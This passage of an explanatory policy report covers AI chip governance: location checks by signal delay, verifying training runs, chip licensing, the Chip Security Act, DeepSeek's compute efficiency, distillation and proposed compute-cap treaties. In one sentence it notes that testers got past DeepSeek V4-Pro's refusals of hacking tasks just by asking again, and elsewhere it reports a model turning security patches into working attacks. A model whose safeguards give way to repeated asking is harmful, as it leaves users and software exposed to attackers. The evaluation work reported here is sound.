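Sellers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies, so someone eventually has to inspect the chips in person. Inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the records. This takes a lot of staff time and can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced the missing machines with non-working replicas carrying copied labels, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips, which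 owners who had resold them could not do.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that is switched on and connected to the internet can help to show where it is. A "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

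maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip's reply to a signal arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km from the sender. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer for enforcement because part of the route might use radio links, which are faster than fibre.

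Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur says that its chips are in the city. The nearest part of mainland China or Hainan is more than 1,800 km away, so a reply to a local server within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is in neither place. In Hanoi the same reply would prove very little, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. The reply would have to arrive in less than a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it, to rule out China. The method works best where the suspected destination is far away or where there are many landmark servers.

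Indirect routes and network congestion only add time, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to narrow down a chip's location despite these delays. For example, a regulator can use past measurements from each server to map where a chip with a given delay probably is, then find the place that best fits the delays from all the servers. This gives a smaller area than the firm limit set by the speed of light, but the estimate is probabilistic and depends on normal network conditions.

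Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, in a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that the method could be ready in two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would take about one year. The estimates may differ because they assume different opponents. A treaty partner with a state's resources could attack the chips in ways that an ordinary smuggler could not, and according to the 2025 paper, the H100's protection against reinstalling old, less secure firmware may not be strong enough.

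Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. These demonstrations show that existing chips can prove their identity and respond to a server. They provide much less evidence of how often the system would raise false alarms or how well it would resist owners trying to deceive it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) is part of related research on recognising a chip by its physical peculiarities. A 2020 proposal used the pattern of errors that a graphics processor makes.

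By measuring signal delay, the authority can learn which chip answered, roughly where it is and that it is switched on, without gaining access to the user's work. But this method can't track chips in boxes, and smugglers usually divert them during shipping. The authority would notice only that the chips had never answered from their approved destination. A chip that doesn't answer may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre with no internet connection. If 2 percent of 100,000 legitimately owned chips didn't answer in a given week, the authority would get 2,000 false alarms. It would have to look for patterns, such as a whole shipment that never came online, and send inspectors to investigate.

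### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

A regulator that knows where a chip is still can't tell whether its owner is training a model above a legal threshold. Each chip could count its operations, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. Even if the counts were perfect, an authority would have to establish which chips had worked on the same model before adding them up. In a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 29,000 H100s, each chip performs only about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a chip that answered users' questions for 100 days might show the same number.

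Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, starts from the model instead. He supposes that a developer has agreed to limits on large training runs but might break them, and that inspectors want to find out without learning the developer's secrets. The scheme works as follows:

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, saves a record of the model's weights, or parameters, in its memory. The record can be a short code calculated from the weights. The same weights always produce the same code, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
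2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run, such as the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, to show how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the saved codes.
4. The developer has to produce a training history that accounts for each code. Inspectors can repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they lead to the weights that the developer claims.
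5. A register follows specialised AI chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster that the inspectors don't know about.

A forbidden training run would leave codes on the chips that no permitted run could have produced. Inspectors would not need to watch the training as it happened. They could check a small part of it afterwards, using a small fraction of the computing power the full run took.

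Inspectors would not need to examine many chips either. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all 1,000. If the run used 29,000 chips, checking ten would give them a 97 percent chance of finding at least one, provided every chip in the run had saved a record. Large runs are the easiest to catch, and finding a small run in a huge cluster would take many more inspections. Shavit also deliberately excludes consumer devices, so the scheme would not find the small team with ordinary computers that worried McGinnis.

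The weakest part is the training history, because a dishonest developer could try to invent one. Shavit describes detecting false histories as a research problem, a new version of the problem computer scientists call "proof of learning". The scheme also needs firmware that the owner can't alter, and chips bought before the scheme began would have no saved records. The machine that repeats part of the training has access to the developer's data and methods, so both sides would have to trust it.

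### Chips that enforce the rules

Other researchers wanted to build limits into the chips themselves, so that inspectors would have less to discover. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed that each chip contain a secure module that would let it run only with an up-to-date licence. The manufacturer or a regulator could refuse to renew the licence if the chip had gone to the wrong owner. They pointed out that many of the necessary components already existed. Phones, for instance, block software that the manufacturer has not signed. It is harder to protect the module from an owner who has a laboratory and plenty of time to tamper with the chip.

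Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, examined two designs the same year. With "offline licensing", a chip would do a limited amount of work before it needed a new licence, which the owner could load without connecting the chip to the internet. With a "fixed set", the manufacturer would let each chip exchange data quickly with only a small group of others. The owner could still run finished models but could not join thousands of chips to train a large one. Hibbard had wanted much the same result from his chips in 2003. The RAND team hoped governments would exempt chips with such features from export controls, giving manufacturers a reason to include them.

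A more flexible design, which its supporters call FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), adds a secure processor that checks whatever passes between the AI chip and the outside world. It could enforce many rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because a government could trust that the rules would be enforced wherever the chip was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a separate processor, though easier to protect physically, creates a single point of failure.

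Under these designs, a licensing authority might be able to shut down a chip while learning almost nothing about its user. Shavit's scheme, by contrast, lets inspectors learn a lot about a training run but gives them no power to stop it.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has taken up only the less ambitious idea of checking where chips are. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. The Senate bill would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have ordered a study of further measures, including ways to verify what chips were computing.

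The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that any advanced chips it exported would not end up with the Chinese military.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to issue final rules and let exporters comply through signal delay, regular on-site audits, or statements by a reliable company that it still controls all its chips. A data centre with no internet connection could therefore use audits. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, Commerce could require a report after allowing time for repairs. It could also keep a record of the location and current user of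 every exported chip.

The text addresses several of industry's complaints. It covers only chips for data centres, requires no physical changes to the hardware, and lets the Commerce Department waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against foreign chips. It also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a "kill switch", a means of disabling a chip remotely, though that wording does not forbid one.

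The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, mostly to pay about ten more employees. A staff of that size could not inspect the world's data centres, so exporters and their customers would do most of the checking.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by 11 November the Senate's defence bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for exploring location checks. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December. Congress had still not agreed on the final defence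 bill.

Even if the act passes, it would not apply to chips inside the United States. It would help enforce export controls, but it would not give regulators a way to check whether an American developer had correctly counted its training compute.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long denied that many AI chips were being diverted. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although researchers had already published estimates of large-scale smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

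Foster, however, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could use to monitor their chips in different data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Installation was optional at that stage, so a smuggler could leave it out.

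On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the location software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and will provide evidence for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. The rollout is by far the largest use of location software so far, but Commerce had approved many more chips, 879,868, for Chinese buyers alone by May. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed what it will do to a customer that refuses.

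The announcement came during the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore that US authorities were investigating for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

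### The dispute over backdoors

China reacted to the Chip Security Act long before Congress was close to passing it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to enter or control it. Washington had agreed to allow H20 sales again only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and US experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

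Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should never have them, because hackers as well as governments could exploit a deliberate weakness. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that let the authorities read users' messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor at the time, and Beijing had a commercial motive, since suspicion of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers.

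Some American critics share the worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function could weaken systems that depend on the chips, both in the United States and in allied countries. Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that tracking is not yet workable and might do more harm than good. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that chips already report their temperature and power use, and that adding a location check would require little technical change. Trade associations want the technology tested globally before any law requires it. The fund calls this a catch-22 because nobody can run such a test without deploying the system.

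Reber's argument is much stronger against licensing than against signal delay. Software that signs a random number gives an outsider one fact about a chip and no control over it. It still adds code that an attacker might exploit, but the owner could examine that code if Nvidia published it. A licensing module must be able to stop the chip, which creates the risks of sabotage and political abuse that Sastry and colleagues warned about.

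Privacy depends on how much location data the authority keeps. Measuring signal delay usually shows which country or region a chip is in, but not which building. A regulator that only wants to know whether a chip is in China could record that and discard the rest. A register of exact addresses would expose far more about where chips are.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects tracking to increase chip sales, because BIS could safely approve exports that it would otherwise have to refuse. But foreign buyers might prefer a Chinese chip that does not report to an American server. China's response is weak evidence that tracking deters buyers, because Beijing discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200 when American law required no tracking.

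Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would only help to find unlicensed chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that his original plan in 2025 would have stopped such chips from starting up. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That bill would require something close to the remote shutdown that Chinese officials accused Nvidia of having in 2025, and that Nvidia said did not exist.

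## DeepSeek and the falling compute cost of a given capability

Chip tracking and export licences can hold back a dangerous AI system only while building that system takes a lot of chips. In early 2025 many people concluded that this was no longer the case. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded in 2023 by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, released an open-weight language model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both models scored close to leading American models on many tests, and DeepSeek said V3 cost less than $6 million to train. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

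That conclusion now looks too strong. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders while using far less computing power, but they have not overtaken them and are still short of chips.

### What it took to train V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have slower chip-to-chip links and which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The main run took 2.664 million of those hours, or just under two months. Preparing the model for longer texts took another 119,000, and later training took only 5,000.

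This figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek left out earlier research and test runs, and the figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster, whose 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. It also excludes the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many small parts, with a selector that sends each token to a few of them. Only the active parameters count towards the computation, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

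6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek's figures, which some people doubted, are consistent with one another. Doing this much computation in 2.664 million chip-hours requires each chip to run at about 35 percent of its top 16-bit speed, which is an ordinary rate.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million hours on H100s to train, 11 times as many hours as V3. Nearly all of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Google researchers had already built very large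 mixture-of-experts models by 2021.

DeepSeek's engineering was more original. The parts of its network sit on different servers and constantly exchange data. Slow links would normally delay these exchanges, but DeepSeek's software schedules most of them while the chips are busy calculating, so the chips rarely have to wait. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. It therefore needed less link speed, which the American rules of 2022 had restricted.

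### Whether ideas had beaten hardware

V3 can be read as evidence that clever methods can make up for missing chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely stop language models from improving in the targeted countries. This revives only part of the insight-driven view, because V3 still took well over a hundred people and a cluster that few universities could afford.

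Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a rival American developer, gave the other reading in January 2025. He argued that the cost of a given capability had been falling for years and that V3 was about where the trend predicted. He also wanted stricter export controls, which would help his company, but independent data broadly support him on the trend. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score:

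| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

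DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used less than a sixth as much compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it should fall about sevenfold over 21 months. V3 also scored seven points higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of that trend, but not far.

The table also shows that compute and capability can be only loosely related. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored one point more than DeepSeek-V3.2 but took about 120 times as much compute, if the estimate for Grok 4 is even roughly right. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to GPT-5 within six months with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

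In a 2024 interview, before V3 came out, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed half of this handicap to their models and training methods and half to their data. V3 probably removed much of that handicap, but not the limit on DeepSeek's supply of chips.

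V3 is also a poor test of strict controls, because DeepSeek could still use H800s, and Liang's hedge fund had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rules. Models from 2026 are better evidence, since by then Chinese companies had been unable to buy H800s legally for more than two years.

### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training compute was 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below the EU threshold. The formula is not accurate to within 3 percent, and the EU also counts later training, so V4-Pro may well exceed the threshold.

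The training compute of DeepSeek's flagship had grown about threefold in 16 months. If the leading developers were still doubling their training compute every six months, theirs would have grown more than sixfold in that time. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests.

A smaller version, V4-Flash, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than V3. DeepSeek reports that, before any later training, it already beat the equivalent version of V3.2 on most tests. These are one company's internal tests, but the comparison isolates the effect of better methods and data fairly well, because the same developer got better results with less computation.

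DeepSeek has been less open about its hardware since V3. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its chips were used for some of V4's training. DeepSeek acknowledged using Nvidia chips but did not say whether export bans covered them. James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) reports that in June the Shenzhen government said a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained the model, which means refining it after the main training run. At 40 percent utilisation, those 1,000 chips would have needed almost a year for the main run.

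Ten thousand Huawei chips could in theory do it in five weeks, and Huawei can make that many. Keeping a large cluster working together without failures is harder. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chipmakers have done well with inference but are struggling with training, which is far more complex. DeepSeek nevertheless plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

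DeepSeek may have little choice but to rely on Huawei. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a company that "cannot buy the compute it needs" and predicts that it will depend mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because tighter rules on rented chips reduced its supply. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* links that shortage to recent American restrictions. If the report is right, compute still limits what these companies can do, even with efficient methods.

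### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter most to the case for compute governance because nobody can recall them once they are released. Most of the strongest are Chinese. Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the closed models of the leading American companies between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to have the higher score.

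Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, which suggests that their developers train towards the public ones. The leading companies also leave some of their best models unreleased. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

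The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It used 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

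AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

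It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. By the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, while Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, thinks the gap moves in cycles, growing when a leading company finds a new method and shrinking as the others work out what it did.

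A lag of half a year gives legislators little time, but it helps people who have to repair software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Safeguards on such models offer little protection. V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

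### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The lag depends partly on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues studied over 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of about three a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the yearly factor at about six, with wide uncertainty, and Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), estimated 16 to 60.

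If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r

A thousandfold fall takes three times as long. It would reduce the need from 29,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, to 29:

| Fall per year | Years for a tenfold fall | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 2.5 |
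| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.7 |

To keep covering the same capability, a legal threshold would have to fall tenfold about every two years at the slowest of these rates, and about every seven months at the fastest. Most legislatures can't pass an amendment in seven months. The dollar cost of reaching that capability falls even faster, because chips also get cheaper.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's team measured how well models predicted text, which leaves out most of what developers gain from reinforcement learning and other later training. Those gains can be large. The updated R1, for example, scored nine points higher than V3 on Epoch's index after only about a fifth more compute. Scher measured how little compute later models needed to match the scores of earlier ones, so his figures include those gains, along with anything the later developers copied.

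A company that matches a rival's model seven months later with a tenth of the compute has cut the compute requirement at a rate of about 50-fold a year. But it did so with the rival's example in front of it, and perhaps with the rival's outputs in its training data. A regulator can use such a rate to judge how quickly an existing capability may spread, but not how much efficiency the leaders gain on new ones, for which the lower estimates are probably closer. All of the higher figures rest on a few years of data and on guesses about how much compute closed models took to train, so extending them over a thousandfold fall is risky.

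### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can save compute by sending a large number of questions to a rival's model and training its own model on the answers. This is a form of distillation, and export controls on chips do not prevent it.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho asked whether distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Some of his evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent, so a very small model can't gain all of R1's ability this way.

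This kind of training takes little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained up to 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs. On 23 April 2026, the day before V4 appeared, the White House accused China of stealing the work of American laboratories on an industrial scale. DeepSeek has said it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI.

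Ho guessed, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. Other ways of catching up seemed less promising to him. Rich companies also hire talented researchers, and they have more compute for the experiments that produce new methods. Copying takes time, and richer companies can copy too, particularly when the company with less compute publishes its models, as DeepSeek does. He called his evidence limited and did not rule out a breakthrough.

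A company can also defend against distillation by closing suspicious accounts, hiding its model's written reasoning, or keeping its best model for selected customers. Anthropic announced stronger defences in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty with such measures. These defences affect how long an advantage in chips lasts, although they don't involve counting chips.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

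R1 got much of its ability from reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful lines of reasoning more likely. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 5 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3. Developers have since spent much more on this stage. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate models to specialize in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

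Most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, used to generate attempts, so it suits scattered data centres and chips like the H20. Inspectors who look for one enormous cluster may miss more of this computation.

Reasoning models also need more computation each time someone uses them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers add inference compute mostly when customers use a model, thresholds on training compute will miss a growing part of what makes the system capable. But each use would also become more expensive, so anyone who stole the parameters would still need many chips to get the best results. Ord thought this would make open-weight models and stolen parameters less important than people had supposed.

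In Ord's other scenario, developers use the extra inference within training. They could let a model reason at length, train the next model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat. The new abilities would then be in the parameters, and using them would take little compute. Ord found the effects of this harder to predict and thought they might extend to a form of self-improvement.

Current prices weaken his first argument. A simulated attack in AISI's tests could use up to 100 million tokens, which would have cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. DeepSeek designed V4-Pro to use less computation on long texts, and at a length of a million tokens it needs only 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2. But V4-Pro performed well behind the leading models on the long attack.

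Memory is a larger obstacle than price for anyone who wants to run such a model privately. Even at four bits per parameter, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, more than the 640 in a server with eight H100s. But a company or a criminal group could rent two such servers easily enough, and no current threshold on training or rented clusters would apply to them.

### Why efficiency also helps the largest developers

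Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown answered part of the DeepSeek argument before DeepSeek released V3. Their paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separated two results of cheaper training: an access effect, in which more people can afford to reach any given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which everyone gets better performance from the compute they already have.

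Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and another 10²⁴, and a new method makes both ten times as efficient. The smaller developer can now train a model that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, and the larger one can train a model that would have taken 10²⁷. The larger developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute and will probably reach new capabilities first. Sastry and colleagues likewise expected that regulators would still be able to see the most advanced work while older capabilities spread. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

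The record since 2023 fits this account fairly well. DeepSeek published its methods and American companies were free to use them, and every model at the top of Epoch's index has still been American. The performance effect depends on new methods working at least as well on large clusters as on small ones. Ho notes that some, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute as training gets larger, which would widen the lead. The effect also depends on the leaders continuing to spend more. If they ran out of money, or a treaty capped their training runs, the others could catch up.

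Pilz, Heim and Brown, like Sastry and colleagues, wanted to use the leaders' head start to prepare defences. Large developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to governments. AISI also describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare. The head start is more useful against some dangers than others. A company can use a stronger model to find and repair flaws in its software before attackers get a weaker one. A country facing a new pathogen would need vaccines and protective equipment, which take longer to produce than the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking.

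## Proposed treaties to cap AI training

A head start over weaker developers helps only if people can use it to prepare a defence. Some researchers think no defence would work against superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, and they want governments to stop the leading developers too. They propose treaties that would set a hard limit on training compute in every country. In 2024, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested 10²⁴. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on algorithms, so governments would again face the problem of regulating ideas.

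### Yudkowsky since 2023

In March 2023 *TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called on governments to "shut down all the large GPU clusters", the groups of graphics processors used to train the most powerful AIs. He proposed an international agreement to cap the computing power that anyone, including armed forces, could use for training. Governments would lower the cap as algorithms improved and track every GPU sold. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, its members should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at the risk of war.

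In 2006 he would not support a rule against using supercomputers for AI research, but he conceded that regulators might be able to control a small number of very expensive machines. By 2023 the most capable AIs, the ones he feared most, were trained on machines of that kind, so his concession applied to them. Large training runs also resembled the "brute-force" route to AI that he had warned about in 2003.

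Yudkowsky still believed that one superintelligence built anywhere would be enough to kill everyone, so a ban still needed every country's cooperation, which he had considered unworkable in 2006. In 2023 he proposed using force against countries that refused. He also still thought that software mattered as much as hardware. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, the necessary measures would become onerous and would fail sooner. His old argument against regulation would then apply again.

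Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AIs trained only on biology, without text from the internet, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. Seven months later, Executive Order 14110 set a much stricter reporting threshold for biological models than for others. The order was meant to address the risk of people using AI to make weapons, while Yudkowsky was mainly worried about AI that could talk and plan.

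### Aguirre's limits on training and running AI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, circulated his own plan that year. The revised version, *Close the Gates* (2024), compared large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

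Aguirre's example would bar anyone from using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a neural network, or from running one at more than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of ten H100s. The training total would include the computation used to prepare the data and to make any earlier network that contributed to the new one so, unlike under the EU's counting rules, a developer could not avoid the limit by distilling a larger model.

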